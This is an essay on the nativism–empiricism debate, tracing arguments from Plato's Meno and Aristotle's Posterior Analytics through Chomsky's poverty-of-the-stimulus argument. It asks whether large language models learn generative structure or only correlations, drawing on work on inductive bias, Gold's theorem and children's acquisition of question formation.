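# Whether Large Language Models Learn Structure or Only Correlations: The Plato–Aristotle Debate on Innate Knowledge and Learning from Experience

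## How minds get a world from the senses: the problem and two ancient answers

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about where knowledge of the world comes from. Nativists hold that learning depends on innate knowledge or mechanisms, meaning ones that a learner has before the experience in question and that are specific to one subject, such as grammar, number or the behaviour of objects. Empiricists hold that experience is enough, given a few general-purpose ways of learning from it. Nativism is usually traced to Plato, and popular accounts trace empiricism to Aristotle. The dispute now extends to large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text. LLMs write fluent prose and working computer code, but researchers disagree over whether they have learned structure, meaning the rules and causes that generate what a learner observes, or only correlations, meaning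 the regularities that make it possible to predict one observation from another.

In *Making AI More Human* (2017), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik writes that her five-year-old grandson Augie had concluded that because a newly discovered titanosaur in a New York museum ate plants, it was not really scary. Yet Augie receives only photons at his retinas and disturbances of the air at his eardrums. In the Conversations with Tyler podcast interview *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), she asked how scientists get from the same photons to knowledge of quarks: "How do we ever get from the data to the theory?" She singled out the special case of how people work out what causes what from a mass of data. Her answer is that children form and test causal theories much as scientists do.

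Vision alone shows the gap between what the senses receive and what is in the world. An object of height *s* at a distance *d*, with its midpoint level with the eye, fills an angle of 2 arctan(*s*/2*d*). A post 1 m tall at 10 m fills 2 arctan(0.05), or about 5.7 degrees. So do a 2 m post at 20 m, a 10 cm toy at 1 m and a 30 m tower at 300 m. The image determines the ratio of height to distance, but studying that one image more closely cannot reveal either quantity.

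More data help, but the observer still needs assumptions to interpret them. If the observer steps 1 m to the side, the direction of the near post changes by about 5.7 degrees and that of the far post by only about 2.9. The observer can then tell which post is nearer, provided the posts stand still. But a 2 m post at 20 m that slid 1 m the other way during the step would also shift by 5.7 degrees, so judging distance from the shift requires an assumption about whether the posts move. Gopnik mentions in the interview that some people describe vision as "inverse graphics". A graphics program computes the one image that a camera would record of a scene. Vision has to work back from the image to a scene, and many scenes fit. Whatever the learner uses to choose one of them is not in the image. The learner either had it from the start or got it from earlier experience, which also consisted of ambiguous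 images.

### Plato: learning as recollection

Plato answers that a learner recovers knowledge the soul already has. He proposes this to address the puzzle that someone who does not know what virtue is seems unable to look for it, since he would not recognise the right answer if he found it. If the answer is already within him, the search makes sense, like trying to remember the name that goes with a face.

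In Plato's *Meno* (82b–86b), Socrates demonstrates this on an enslaved boy who speaks Greek but has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides of 2 feet and an area of 4 square feet, then asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says 4 feet. Socrates draws that square, and the boy sees that its area is four times that of the first. He then tries 3 feet and gets an area of 9 square feet. When he admits that he does not know the answer, Socrates counts this as progress because the boy no longer mistakes a guess for knowledge.

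Socrates now puts four of the original squares together into one large square and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts its square in half, so the tilted square contains four halves of 2 square feet each, or 8 square feet in total. Its side is the diagonal of the original square (√8, or about 2.83 feet). The boy agrees at each step. Socrates then argues that the boy gave only his own opinions and that nobody ever taught him geometry. He concludes that the boy did not acquire the knowledge in this life, so his soul must always have had it.

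Many readers doubt that the opinions were the boy's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* reports the usual complaint that the questions feed him the solution. Socrates does draw the decisive line himself, while the boy mostly says yes. The complaint is weaker for the earlier stage, where the boy sees for himself that sides of 4 feet and 3 feet both fail, but there he shows only that he can count squares and follow an inference. Socrates considers only two explanations, that the boy was taught in this life or that he had the opinions before it. He passes over the possibility that the boy worked out the result on the spot, from a diagram and a general ability to reason.

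In the *Phaedo* (74–76), Plato gives a tighter argument, about equality. Two sticks that look equal in one respect may look unequal in another, but equality itself never looks unequal, so the sticks and equality are different things. People who see the sticks also notice that they fall short of exact equality, which requires already knowing what exact equality is. Socrates adds that people see and hear from birth, so they must have had this knowledge before birth, lost it at birth, and regained it by using their senses. He extends the conclusion to beauty, goodness, justice and everything else of that kind.

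Socrates and Simmias, his partner in the discussion, agree that people come to think of equality only through sight, touch or some other sense. But they claim that the senses prompt this knowledge without being able to supply it. The doubtful step is the inference that anyone who notices things falling short of a standard must have known the standard beforehand. A carpenter who keeps trimming two planks to match finds smaller and smaller differences between them, and might form the idea of exact equality by imagining the last difference gone. Socrates also concedes that the argument depends on the existence of what philosophers call Plato's Forms, abstract realities such as absolute equality and absolute beauty. Later nativists could drop the Forms and still argue that experience provides too little to explain what we know, so something must be innate.

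### Aristotle: from perception to the universal

Aristotle, Plato's pupil, takes up the question in the last chapter of a treatise on scientific proof. Proofs start from principles, which need a source of their own. He denies both that people have these principles from birth and that they could acquire them with nothing to start from. In his account, people start with perception, a natural capacity, common to all animals, for telling one thing from another.

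Aristotle says in the *Posterior Analytics* (II.19) that some animals retain in the soul what they perceive, and this is memory. Many memories of the same thing make up a single experience. Once the universal has settled in the soul as one thing distinct from its many instances, experience gives rise to the craftsman's skill and the scientist's knowledge. A physician might learn in roughly this way. She sees that a patient is pale and remembers him. Many memories of pale patients who were ill form an experience, and she begins to expect illness when she sees pallor. She has a craft when she can tell which of those cases were caused by bad food.

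Aristotle compares the process to a rout in battle, in which one fleeing soldier makes a stand, then another, until the formation is restored. The comparison describes the result more than the mechanism. To group the right memories together, the mind has to sort them by the right feature, and it is hard to see how it could do that before it has the concept. Aristotle replies only that the soul is so constituted that this can happen, which leaves much for a later theory of learning to explain.

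In *De Anima* (III.4), Aristotle uses his other famous image, comparing the intellect to a writing tablet with nothing yet written on it. He uses it to make a point about potential, though it resembles the blank slate of later empiricism. The intellect is potentially whatever it can think, but actually nothing until it has thought. Just as an empty tablet can already take writing, the soul can already perceive, retain and compare before it has any knowledge.

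Plato and Aristotle were also closer than the usual contrast suggests. Adamson, in *Posterior Analytics 2.19*, reports wide agreement that Aristotle's chapter alludes to Plato twice. The chapter addresses a problem close to the one in the *Meno*, and its sequence from the senses to memory and onward has a clear source in another passage of the *Phaedo* (96b).

### Where the modern labels mislead

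Recollection is a doctrine about an immortal soul and does not anticipate genetics. Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* contrasts older nativists, who gave innate knowledge a supernatural source, with present-day ones, who look to natural processes such as evolution. Natural selection could explain how an organism begins life with useful structure that no individual ever learned. In the *Phaedo*, however, the soul acquired its knowledge before birth, so the question remains how it came to know equality then.

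Calling Aristotle an empiricist obscures how he thought perception works. He held that perception conveys a thing's form to the mind without its matter, and that this form includes the thing's intelligible nature as well as its colour and shape. Someone who looks at a horse therefore takes in something of what it is to be a horse, as well as how it looks. On this view the senses supply everything essential, so Aristotle doesn't need innate knowledge. Gopnik's puzzle would not arise for him in the form she gives it, because he would deny that only photons reach the senses. This is one reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy declines to call him the first empiricist.

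Aristotle also did not think that knowledge consists in noticing which things occur together. The article *Αἴσθησις, Ἐμπειρία, and the Advent of Universals in Posterior Analytics II 19* (2010) interprets his "experience" as a capacity to form expectations about new members of a kind from memories of earlier ones, before one has a concept of the kind. On this reading, his image of the rout describes how that capacity is perfected into a concept that can support proof. If this interpretation is right, a learner that predicted well and did nothing else would have experience in Aristotle's sense but not knowledge.

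Pairing Plato with Aristotle is partly shorthand. A profile of Gopnik in Quartz sets the two against each other and quotes her on "top-down versus bottom-up" approaches to the question. A top-down learner uses what it already knows to interpret new data, and a bottom-up learner extracts patterns from the data themselves. But in her own 2017 article, Gopnik traces the bottom-up approach to the philosophers David Hume and John Stuart Mill and the psychologists Ivan Pavlov and B. F. Skinner, and doesn't include Aristotle. Hume is a much better example of the approach, since he thought people had only regularities in experience to learn from.

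### From Locke to Chomsky

In seventeenth-century physics, light carried only a pattern of motion to the eye, not Aristotle's forms, and this made nativism attractive again. René Descartes argued that the senses present only the changing appearances of a piece of wax, so the idea of a lasting physical object must come from the mind. John Locke attacked innate principles in 1690. He argued that if they existed, everyone would be aware of them and assent to them, but young children do not. He added that if experience can account for all knowledge, a theory with one source is simpler than a theory with two. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz replied that the mind can hold things it is unaware of, and compared it to a block of marble whose veins already mark out the figure of Hercules. He also argued that experience can show that something is true but not that it must be true. The boy in the *Meno*, for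 example, sees one pair of squares in the dust but comes to know something about every such pair.

Hume thought that people do not grasp necessity in nature, and that they base their expectations on how things have appeared in the past. Immanuel Kant answered that the mind itself imposes space, time and causality on whatever it experiences, much as a digital camera gives every photograph a grid of pixels, so the order people find belongs to appearances and not to things in themselves. Kant denied that there are innate concepts, though Vanzo, in *Leibniz on Innate Ideas and Kant on the Origin of the Categories*, argues that by two common definitions his basic concepts are as innate as Leibniz's. Philosophers then largely lost interest in the question until the linguist Noam Chomsky revived it in the twentieth century. In *Knowledge of language* (1986), Chomsky used the name "Plato's problem"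 for the question of how people know so much from such limited evidence. He held that children hear too little to learn grammar from experience alone, and that an innate biological endowment makes up the difference. Hornstein (1998), in *Noam Chomsky*, compares human speech to flight in birds.

### Large language models as a new kind of learner

An LLM begins with no knowledge of any language. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values; large models have billions of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the formula calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Suppose the training text contains "The ice cube in the hot tea began to melt", and the model, given everything before "melt", assigns that word a probability of 0.20. The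 error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here 1.61. The training program calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. If the probability of "melt" rises to 0.25, the error falls to 1.39.

The program repeats this over up to trillions of tokens of text. Nobody supplies a grammar, a dictionary or an account of heat. To write, the trained model computes a probability for each possible next token. Software then picks a token based on these probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

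This stage, which engineers call pretraining, yields a system that continues text. To make it useful, developers usually train it to imitate examples of good answers and then train it by reward. The model produces several answers to a request, and people or a second network trained on people's preferences score them. The training program then adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check, such as running the code's tests. A finished LLM has therefore been trained to do more than predict text, so evidence about what prediction alone can produce has to come from models that have had only pretraining.

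Dupre observes in *Innateness and Language* that empiricists no longer defend a literally blank slate. They accept that the innate mind is complex but deny that it includes systems dedicated to language. LLMs bear on this old dispute because they start without such systems. Their design and learning procedure make some generalisations easier for them than others, but engineers use much the same design for images and sound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, the core idea of the recent debate is that the models have no language-specific knowledge or biases before training, yet produce well-formed and appropriate language afterwards. The literature is already massive, and the encyclopedia cites Futrell and Mahowald's *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) as an overview.

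If the description is accurate, at least one kind of learner can learn fluent language from text without a dedicated language faculty, but this doesn't show that children learn the same way. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues call LLMs useless for linguistics. They object that the models need vast amounts of data, whereas a child's language grows with minimal input. They also object that the models analyse strings of words, whereas human language rests on an internal system that generates hierarchical structures of thought. These objections are independent, because a model could need far more text than any child hears and still learn hierarchical structure.

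## Two separate questions: innate or learned, structure or correlation

The two objections from Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues concern different questions. How much text a learner needs bears on how much it started with, and so on whether its knowledge is innate or learned. Whether it analyses strings of words or nested phrases bears on whether it ends up with structure or correlation. The questions are easy to confuse because the best-known nativists argue for innate rules and the best-known empiricists for learned associations. *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier, 2011) calls the two questions "logically separable" in the case of language, and observes that researchers have mostly explored only these two of the four possible combinations.

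| | Innate | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Chickens act as if light comes from above, even after growing up in light from below | A learner works out from everyday speech that sentences consist of phrases inside phrases |
| Association | People like the taste of sugar | A dog comes to expect food when it hears a bell |

*Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* (Colombo, 2017) describes how Hershberger raised the chickens in cages lit from below and found that they still behaved as though the light were overhead. Their assumption is a small piece of structure, because it concerns the hidden arrangement that produces the shading on an object. According to *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity* (Laurence and Margolis, 2015), the liking for sugar is one of a handful of built-in tendencies that even some empiricists accept. It ties a taste to a response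 and contains nothing about why sugar is useful, so an artificial sweetener also triggers it.

Learning by association is not the same thing as empiricism, as the example of Pavlov's dog shows. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) describes the dog as learning to pass from a representation of the bell to a representation of the food that reliably follows. This explains how the dog learns but leaves open how much innate structure the dog brought to the task. Rothschild notes that associative learning could operate on innately structured representations.

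Perfors and colleagues studied how structure could be learned by modelling an ideal learner, one that makes the best possible use of its evidence. It could represent several kinds of grammar, some built from nested phrases and some not. They argue that typical speech to children is enough for such a learner to settle on nested phrases without innate knowledge that language works that way. The learner could represent these grammars from the start, so it learned only which kind fits. The result concerns what the evidence supports, and real children may not use that evidence as well.

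### What "innate" means, and why nobody defends a blank slate

Here, a trait is innate if the learner has it before the experience in question. Colombo lists stricter definitions. Some philosophers require that the trait develop the same way across many environments, others that psychology be unable to explain how anyone acquires it, and others that only natural selection could explain it.

A trait can be innate on one of these definitions and not on another. Adams and colleagues, whose work Colombo reports, showed adults shaded shapes that seemed to be lit from the side and let them confirm the shapes by touch. The adults' assumption about where light comes from then shifted towards the side. If innate traits have to be rigid, this assumption is not innate in humans. On the simpler definition it may still be innate, because a learner can revise something it had from the start. Thomas and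 colleagues found that older children rely on the assumption more than younger ones do. This is consistent with learning, but traits such as beards also develop late without being learned.

Laurence and Margolis point out that there would be no empiricists if empiricism meant that the mind starts with nothing. They quote the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who wrote that even the behaviourist, who explains behaviour by conditioning, is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". Before it could be conditioned, Pavlov's dog had to be able to hear the bell, want the food, and have some process for linking events that occur close together. If it had learned that process, it would have needed an earlier process to learn it with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Associationist Theories of Thought* concludes that every theorist has to stop this regress by accepting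 that some mental processes are innate.

The psychologist Gary Marcus describes cognition as f(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*), a function of algorithms (*a*), representational formats (*r*), innate knowledge (*k*) and experience (*e*). On his account, an empiricist sets *r* and *k* to zero, reduces *a* to almost nothing and attributes the rest to *e*. Buckner (2023) objects in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* that nearly all influential empiricists have accepted more innate structure than this. The formula is still useful for locating the real disagreement, over how much *k* includes and how specialised *a* is.

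According to Laurence and Margolis, empiricists and nativists disagree about whether innate systems are nearly all domain-general, meaning usable on any subject, or include many domain-specific ones, each built for a single subject. A typical empiricist thinks a child uses the same few general systems to form concepts of number and of other people's goals, and that the concepts differ because the experiences differ. A nativist may think the child has one innate system for number and another for goals. Both sides accept that the child learns, and a domain-specific system can help with learning. For example, an innate system for food might help an animal learn which local plants to eat.

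Perfors and colleagues warn that people often confuse "innate" with "language-specific." A general capacity for memory is innate but not limited to language, while knowledge of French verbs is specific to language but learned.

### Inductive bias and priors

Any set of observations fits more than one generalisation. After 2, 4, 8, the next number is 16 if each number is double the last, but 14 if the steps grow by two. An inductive bias, which need not be innate, is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another when both fit the observations.

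A prior expresses such a bias as probabilities that the learner assigns before it sees the data. Suppose a grey disc in a picture is brighter at the top. It could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below, and both would produce the same image. If bumps and dents are equally common, and the learner gives a probability of 0.9 to light from above, Bayes' rule gives

P(bump | bright top) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

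The learner sees a bump because of its prior about light. With a prior of 0.5, its estimate would stay at 0.5 however many such discs it saw. Chemla and Nefdt (2024) argue more generally in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* that even a flat prior is a prior, and that a learner with no preferences could at best repeat its training data. The no-free-lunch theorem formalizes a related idea.

A bias can make a hypothesis unlikely without ruling it out. A learner that assigns a probability of 0.1 to light coming from below can still come to believe it, which would be impossible if the probability were zero. According to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), the biases of large neural networks look more like soft priors than hard limits on what they can learn. The paper adds that soft priors may be innate and specific to language, so finding one does not settle the argument for either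 side.

### Three meanings of "mere correlation"

Critics often say that LLMs learn only correlations. This is false in the weakest sense of "correlation", which is two things occurring together, like the bell and the food in Pavlov's experiments, or "ice" and "cold" in one sentence. LLMs also use word order. A learner that recorded only which words share a sentence could not tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

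An LLM's next-token probabilities form a distribution conditional on the whole context so far, and this distribution can be as complicated as whatever produced the text. The right continuation of "47 + 38 =" is 85. A system that gets every such continuation right, for numbers of any length, must contain some procedure for addition, because no finite list could hold all the answers. Learning correlations, in the sense of learning this distribution, therefore does not exclude learning rules and may require it.

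Even a perfect predictor might, in another sense, have only correlations. A falling barometer predicts a storm, so P(storm | needle low) is high, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not make a storm more likely. Records of undisturbed barometers show the first fact but need not reveal the second, which concerns an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has this difference between observation and intervention in mind when he complains, in a passage Buckner quotes, of a "radical empiricism" that looks for all knowledge in conditional probabilities.

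### What counts as structure

Structure is the rule, hidden state or causal arrangement that generates the observations. Nobody can directly observe whether a learner has it, so the useful test is what the learner can do.

A learner could be asked to add any of 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. If it only stores the answers to 8,000 of them in a table, it cannot answer the other 2,000, whereas a learner that knows how to add the units, carry if necessary and add the tens can answer all 10,000. The second learner also needs less storage, because 100 single-digit sums and the rule for carrying replace the 8,000 entries. It can also work out what would happen if the rule changed. For example, if people carried at eight instead of ten, they would write 7 + 5 as 14, an answer that the first learner could not look up in its table.

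So structure lets a learner handle new cases, compress the data and predict the results of changes. A learner can also have only part of the structure. Suppose the missing 2,000 pairs are a random selection, and a learner has the table and knows only that order makes no difference. It can answer 45 + 37 by looking up 37 + 45, and will get nearly 1,600 of the missing answers this way. A score of almost 80 per cent on unseen sums would therefore be weak evidence that a learner had found the rule for addition. Some networks do pass from memorising sums to computing them, but a test score alone cannot show this.

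Whether a learner can find structure also depends on its computing power, because data can follow a rule that the learner cannot compute its way to. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a short program whose output looks random to anyone without its secret key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) therefore defines structural information relative to an observer with limited computation.

### What is innate in a language model

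If pretraining is the model's experience, whatever engineers fix beforehand is innate. The architecture is the main candidate. A convolutional network, a design common in vision, processes every small patch of an image in the same way, so what it learns about edges in one corner applies in all the others. A transformer, the design behind most LLMs, has a mechanism called attention that lets it draw directly on any earlier word in its context. The tokeniser splits text into the pieces of words that the model takes as input. Engineers usually build it from counts of common letter sequences, so it brings in a little information about language before pretraining begins. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, also reaches some solutions more easily than others.

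These choices affect what a network learns. Chemla and Nefdt cite experiments by Kharitonov and Chaabouni, who trained networks of different designs on examples that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a linear one. Transformers seemed to learn the hierarchical rule. LSTMs, an older design that reads words one at a time, also seemed to learn it when they had attention. Without attention, they learned the linear rule, as did convolutional networks.

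*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a similar contrast between designs, using unnatural variants of English. A small transformer's error on reversed English was 1.26 to 1.33 times its error on ordinary English, while LSTMs showed little difference. But the transformer learned English with an unnatural rule for negation about as well as ordinary English. The evidence that design matters is better than the evidence for a built-in preference for human language, which is thin.

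### Pretraining as learning or as evolution

*The Darwinian mind of the machine*, an essay by van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, draws the line between innate and learned in another way, by comparing pretraining to evolution. Each small change to the weights corresponds to a mutation, and prediction error acts as the selection pressure. On this view, the finished model resembles a newborn with inherited structure more than an adult who has learned a language. Its fluency would not be evidence about whether children learn their language or, as many followers of Chomsky think, have an innate faculty that matures once they hear speech.

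The analogy is loose. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, whereas the training program calculates which way to move each weight. The essay calls the architecture, tokeniser and training objective a "digital genome", but evolution changes genomes, while pretraining changes none of these three. A newborn speaks no language, while a pretrained LLM can already write English and supply recipes and the dates of battles. The essay proposes that, if the analogy holds, a trained model should learn an unfamiliar human language from relatively little data but struggle with an invented one that breaks the principles human languages share.

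A recent experiment comes closer to what evolution would have to do. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a transformer on 150 billion tokens that contained no real language. A new random program generated each training sequence, so the model could not memorise a language and could only get better at working out unfamiliar ones. They froze the weights and tested the model on Wikipedia text in six languages. Guessing uniformly among the 256 possible values of a byte would take 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes of context, the model needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language.

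Here a slow process produced a bias and a fast one used it to learn a particular language, as the evolutionary reading requires. But the bias was not specific to language, because the same model compressed computer code, proteins, DNA and music better than standard compression programs. The reported tests also measure how well the model predicts bytes, which does not directly show whether it has learned grammar. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of their random programs by how well the resulting models performed on real languages, so real language indirectly shaped the model.

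Chemla and Nefdt think this kind of selection runs through the whole field. In their version of the analogy, training is still learning, and evolution is researchers testing huge numbers of models and keeping the ones that do well. If people selected a design because it learns language, its success cannot show that learners need no bias towards language. They argue that a fair test would pick learners at random from those without such a bias and see whether they learn as children do from the same input. They know of no attempt to do this. Their argument is weaker against the view that the bias is general, because transformers also work well on images and sound.

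What to compare with a child depends on whether pretraining is treated as learning or as evolution. If it is learning, the newborn's counterpart is the untrained network, and the two should get similar amounts and kinds of input. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich estimate that a modern model usually gets about a million times more words than a child, tens of trillions against tens of millions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests that the BabyLM challenge, which trains models on a small corpus that includes speech to children, is a better basis for claims about human development. If pretraining is evolution, the newborn's counterpart is the pretrained model, and researchers should measure how much of a new language the model needs before it can use it.

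Anyone who cites an LLM's fluency as evidence against nativism is treating pretraining as learning, and has to account for the model getting far more data than a child does. Treating pretraining as evolution instead removes that problem, but it also means that the model starts the equivalent of childhood with a great deal of knowledge about language, which is roughly what nativists believe about children.

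## The argument that experience is too sparse to learn from

The main argument for innate knowledge of language is Chomsky's claim that children hear too little to learn grammar from experience alone. He named it "the argument from poverty of the stimulus" in 1980, but the reasoning is much older. Perfors and colleagues count Plato's case for innate geometry as an early example. Nativists also use the argument outside language. Cain describes how they apply it to the concept of an object, which infants seem to have before they have had time to learn it.

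Few defenders of the argument have set it out step by step. In *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, Pullum and Scholz (2002) found thirteen claims that writers combine to support it, such as that children learn fast, that they hear many slips of the tongue and that nobody rewards them for good grammar. The version below is close to the one in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026).

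1. A child learning a language has to choose among many possible rules.
2. The child hears a finite number of sentences, and these fit more than one of the rules.
3. Children reliably settle on the correct rule anyway.
4. Therefore something in the child, other than the sentences heard, favours the correct rule.

The "something" in step 4 is an inductive bias, and the three premises allow it to be of almost any kind. Yang and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the bias is specific to language, which requires additional premises.

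### Which word moves in a question

To ask a yes/no question, English speakers usually move an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "will", "is" or "did", to the front. "The man will leave" becomes "Will the man leave?" A child could account for this with either of two rules:

- Front the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- Front the auxiliary of the main clause.

The two rules give the same question for every sentence with only one auxiliary. They give different questions for "The man who did read the book will leave". The first-auxiliary rule produces the ungrammatical "Did the man who read the book will leave?", while the main-clause rule produces "Will the man who did read the book leave?"

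To apply the first-auxiliary rule, a child only has to go through the words in order. The main-clause rule is harder because the child has to treat "the man who did read the book" as a single phrase. One might therefore expect a learner with no preconceptions to start with the first-auxiliary rule, which is wrong. Chomsky claimed that people could go through much or all of their lives without hearing a sentence that decides between the rules, and would still use the right one the first time they needed it. *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* (Legate and Yang, 2002) cites an experiment in which children aged three to five formed questions on which the rules differ, without ever making the error that the first-auxiliary rule predicts.

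The child also has more than two rules to choose from. Legate and Yang mention fronting the last auxiliary, or the one whose position in the sentence is a prime number. Everyday sentences soon rule these out. "Will you wait until dinner is ready?" fronts the first of two auxiliaries, and "Is the little dog hungry?" fronts the fourth word of the statement, which is not a prime position. But there are infinitely many other candidates, and no finite set of sentences could eliminate them all.

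In some cases, nobody tells the child what is wrong. English speakers often shorten "want to" to "wanna", as in "When do you wanna laugh?", but they don't shorten "Who do you want to laugh?" to "Who do you wanna laugh?" According to Yang and colleagues, children get no direct positive evidence for this restriction. A child who overused "wanna" would seem to need a correction, and children get few explicit corrections of their grammar.

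### Grue, Gold's theorem and no free lunch

Learning things other than grammar also requires a bias. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show this. A thing is grue if it is green and examined by some chosen date, such as the end of 2030, or if it is blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Yet the first claim implies that an emerald first dug up in 2031 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. Examining more emeralds before the chosen date would not help decide between them.

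Which hypothesis is simpler depends on the vocabulary that the learner starts with. "Grue" can seem needlessly complicated because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered this objection by adding "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them by the date and green otherwise. A person who grew up with these two words would need a date to define "green", as grue before it and bleen after it. Chomsky makes a related point about questions in a passage that Perfors and colleagues quote. He suggests that the mind's notation for grammar has no way to express "leftmost", in which case the phrase-based rule would be simpler for a child.

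In *Language identification in the limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold proved a result about learning languages. His learner hears only grammatical sentences, one at a time, and guesses the language after each. Nobody corrects it. It succeeds if it eventually guesses correctly and never changes its guess after that.

Suppose that the only word is "ha". Language 1 contains just "ha", Language 2 contains "ha" and "ha ha", and so on, while an infinite language contains every string of "ha"s. An adversary can defeat any learner that can learn all the finite languages by repeating "ha" until the learner guesses Language 1, then "ha ha" until it guesses Language 2, and so on. Every string turns up eventually, so the adversary is presenting the infinite language, but the learner keeps changing its guess forever. A learner that settled on the infinite language early would avoid this problem, but if the true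 language were finite, nothing the learner heard would prove it wrong. Gold showed that no learner can succeed on every language in a collection that includes all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

Many people have taken this as proof that children need innate grammar. Pullum and Scholz think that grossly overstates the result. Parents don't choose their sentences to mislead, and children whose grammar differs slightly from their parents' have still learned to talk. The theorem does show that a learner has to start with a restricted set of languages to meet Gold's standard, but the restriction need not concern grammar. A memory limit that left the learner only a finite number of languages to consider would be enough.

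In the 1990s, the computer scientist David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about learning in general. No method of learning beats any other on new cases when results are averaged equally over all possible worlds. Suppose a learner has to sort three new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical, which can be done in eight ways. If all eight are equally likely to be correct whatever the learner has heard before, any set of guesses will get an average of 1.5 sentences right, the same as coin tosses would.

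The usual reply is that real data do not come from a world picked uniformly from all the possible ones, nearly all of which are noise. No code can shorten even one in 500 of the strings of zeros and ones of a given length by ten digits or more. English sentences have a good deal of regularity, so a learner that favours regular patterns will do better with them than one that does not. This answers the claim that the theorem shows learning is hopeless. But favouring regular patterns is also a bias, so people who give this reply accept step 4 and dispute only how specialised the bias has to be.

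### From some bias to innate principles

People who argue from poverty of the stimulus draw conclusions of very different strength.

| Conclusion | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The learner has some bias | Several rules fit the input, and learners agree on one of them |
| The bias is specific to language | The same, and no general-purpose bias would favour that rule |
| The child innately knows a particular principle | All of this, and the child could neither have learned the principle earlier nor managed with a weaker innate bias |

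Grue, Gold's theorem and the no-free-lunch theorem support only the first of these conclusions, which empiricists already accept. Legate and Yang skip to the last. In their summary of the logic, if people know something that their experience leaves open, that knowledge must be innate. By that logic, people would be born knowing that emeralds are green. Goodman's example shows at most that people have some preference for "green" over "grue", which lets them learn the colour of emeralds.

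Perfors and colleagues make a similar distinction for grammar. Even if children must know that sentences consist of nested phrases before they can learn the rule for forming questions, they need not have been born with that knowledge. They may have learned it from simpler sentences.

Pullum and Scholz argue that linguists have not shown that children have innate knowledge of grammar, though they do not deny that children have it. In their view, a nativist has to specify exactly which rule the child knows and which sentences could have taught it, explain why no learner could acquire the rule without those sentences, and give evidence that children learn it without hearing them. Critics have attacked nearly every part of this.

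### Do children hear the decisive sentences?

Pullum and Scholz accept that a child has to hear sentences on which the two rules for questions disagree, but deny that such sentences are rare. They found one within the first fifteen questions they read in a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles. They also found examples in speech to a two-year-old called Nina, such as "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" This question distinguishes the rules because the first auxiliary in the corresponding statement, "The other dolly that was in here is there", is "was". A speaker who fronted it would ask "Where was the other dolly that in here is?"

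They then estimate how many such questions a child hears. Research by Hart and Risley suggests that even children in the families who talked least, those on welfare, hear about 10 million words by age three. At four words per utterance, that makes 2.5 million utterances, of which about 30 per cent, or 750,000, are questions. If 1 per cent of these questions are decisive, the child hears 7,500 decisive ones.

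Legate and Yang reply that the 1 per cent is far too high. They point out that the recording of Nina that Pullum and Scholz used has more decisive sentences than any of the other 55. In all 56 recordings they found 14 in 46,499 sentences, or 0.03 per cent. For another child, Adam, they found 4 in 20,372, or 0.02 per cent. All 18 were questions with words like "where" and "what". None was a yes/no question with an auxiliary inside its subject, the kind Chomsky used as his example. Yang and colleagues counted more, 0.22 per cent, but that is still only about one in 450.

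To judge whether this is enough, Legate and Yang compare it with the evidence for another rule that English-speaking children learn by about the same age, their third birthday, which is that sentences need a subject. They take the evidence for that rule to be sentences that begin with an empty "there", such as "There is a cat outside", which make up about 1.2 per cent of what adults say to children. The decisive questions in Nina's recordings are 40 times rarer. If children need similar amounts of evidence for similar choices, they could not have learned the rule for questions from so few examples by the age of three.

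The comparison assumes that the two choices are equally difficult and that each decisive sentence is equally informative in both cases. It also uses percentages, but learning depends on how many decisive sentences a child hears. If 14 in every 20,651 questions are decisive, as in Nina's recordings, a child who hears 750,000 questions will hear about 500 decisive ones. At Adam's rate, the child will hear about 340. So on either side's figures, Chomsky was wrong to suggest that a typical child might never hear a decisive sentence. The two sides still disagree about whether a few hundred of them, spread over three years, are enough, and nobody can settle that without a theory of how the child learns.

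If decisive sentences were as rare as Chomsky claimed, it would also be harder to know that everyone learns the right rule. Pullum and Scholz observe that people with the wrong rule could go undetected because they would almost never need to use it. In reply, nativists can cite experiments that prompt children to ask the rare questions. The results mostly support the nativists, although Perfors and colleagues mention a later study in which six- and seven-year-olds occasionally made the predicted error.

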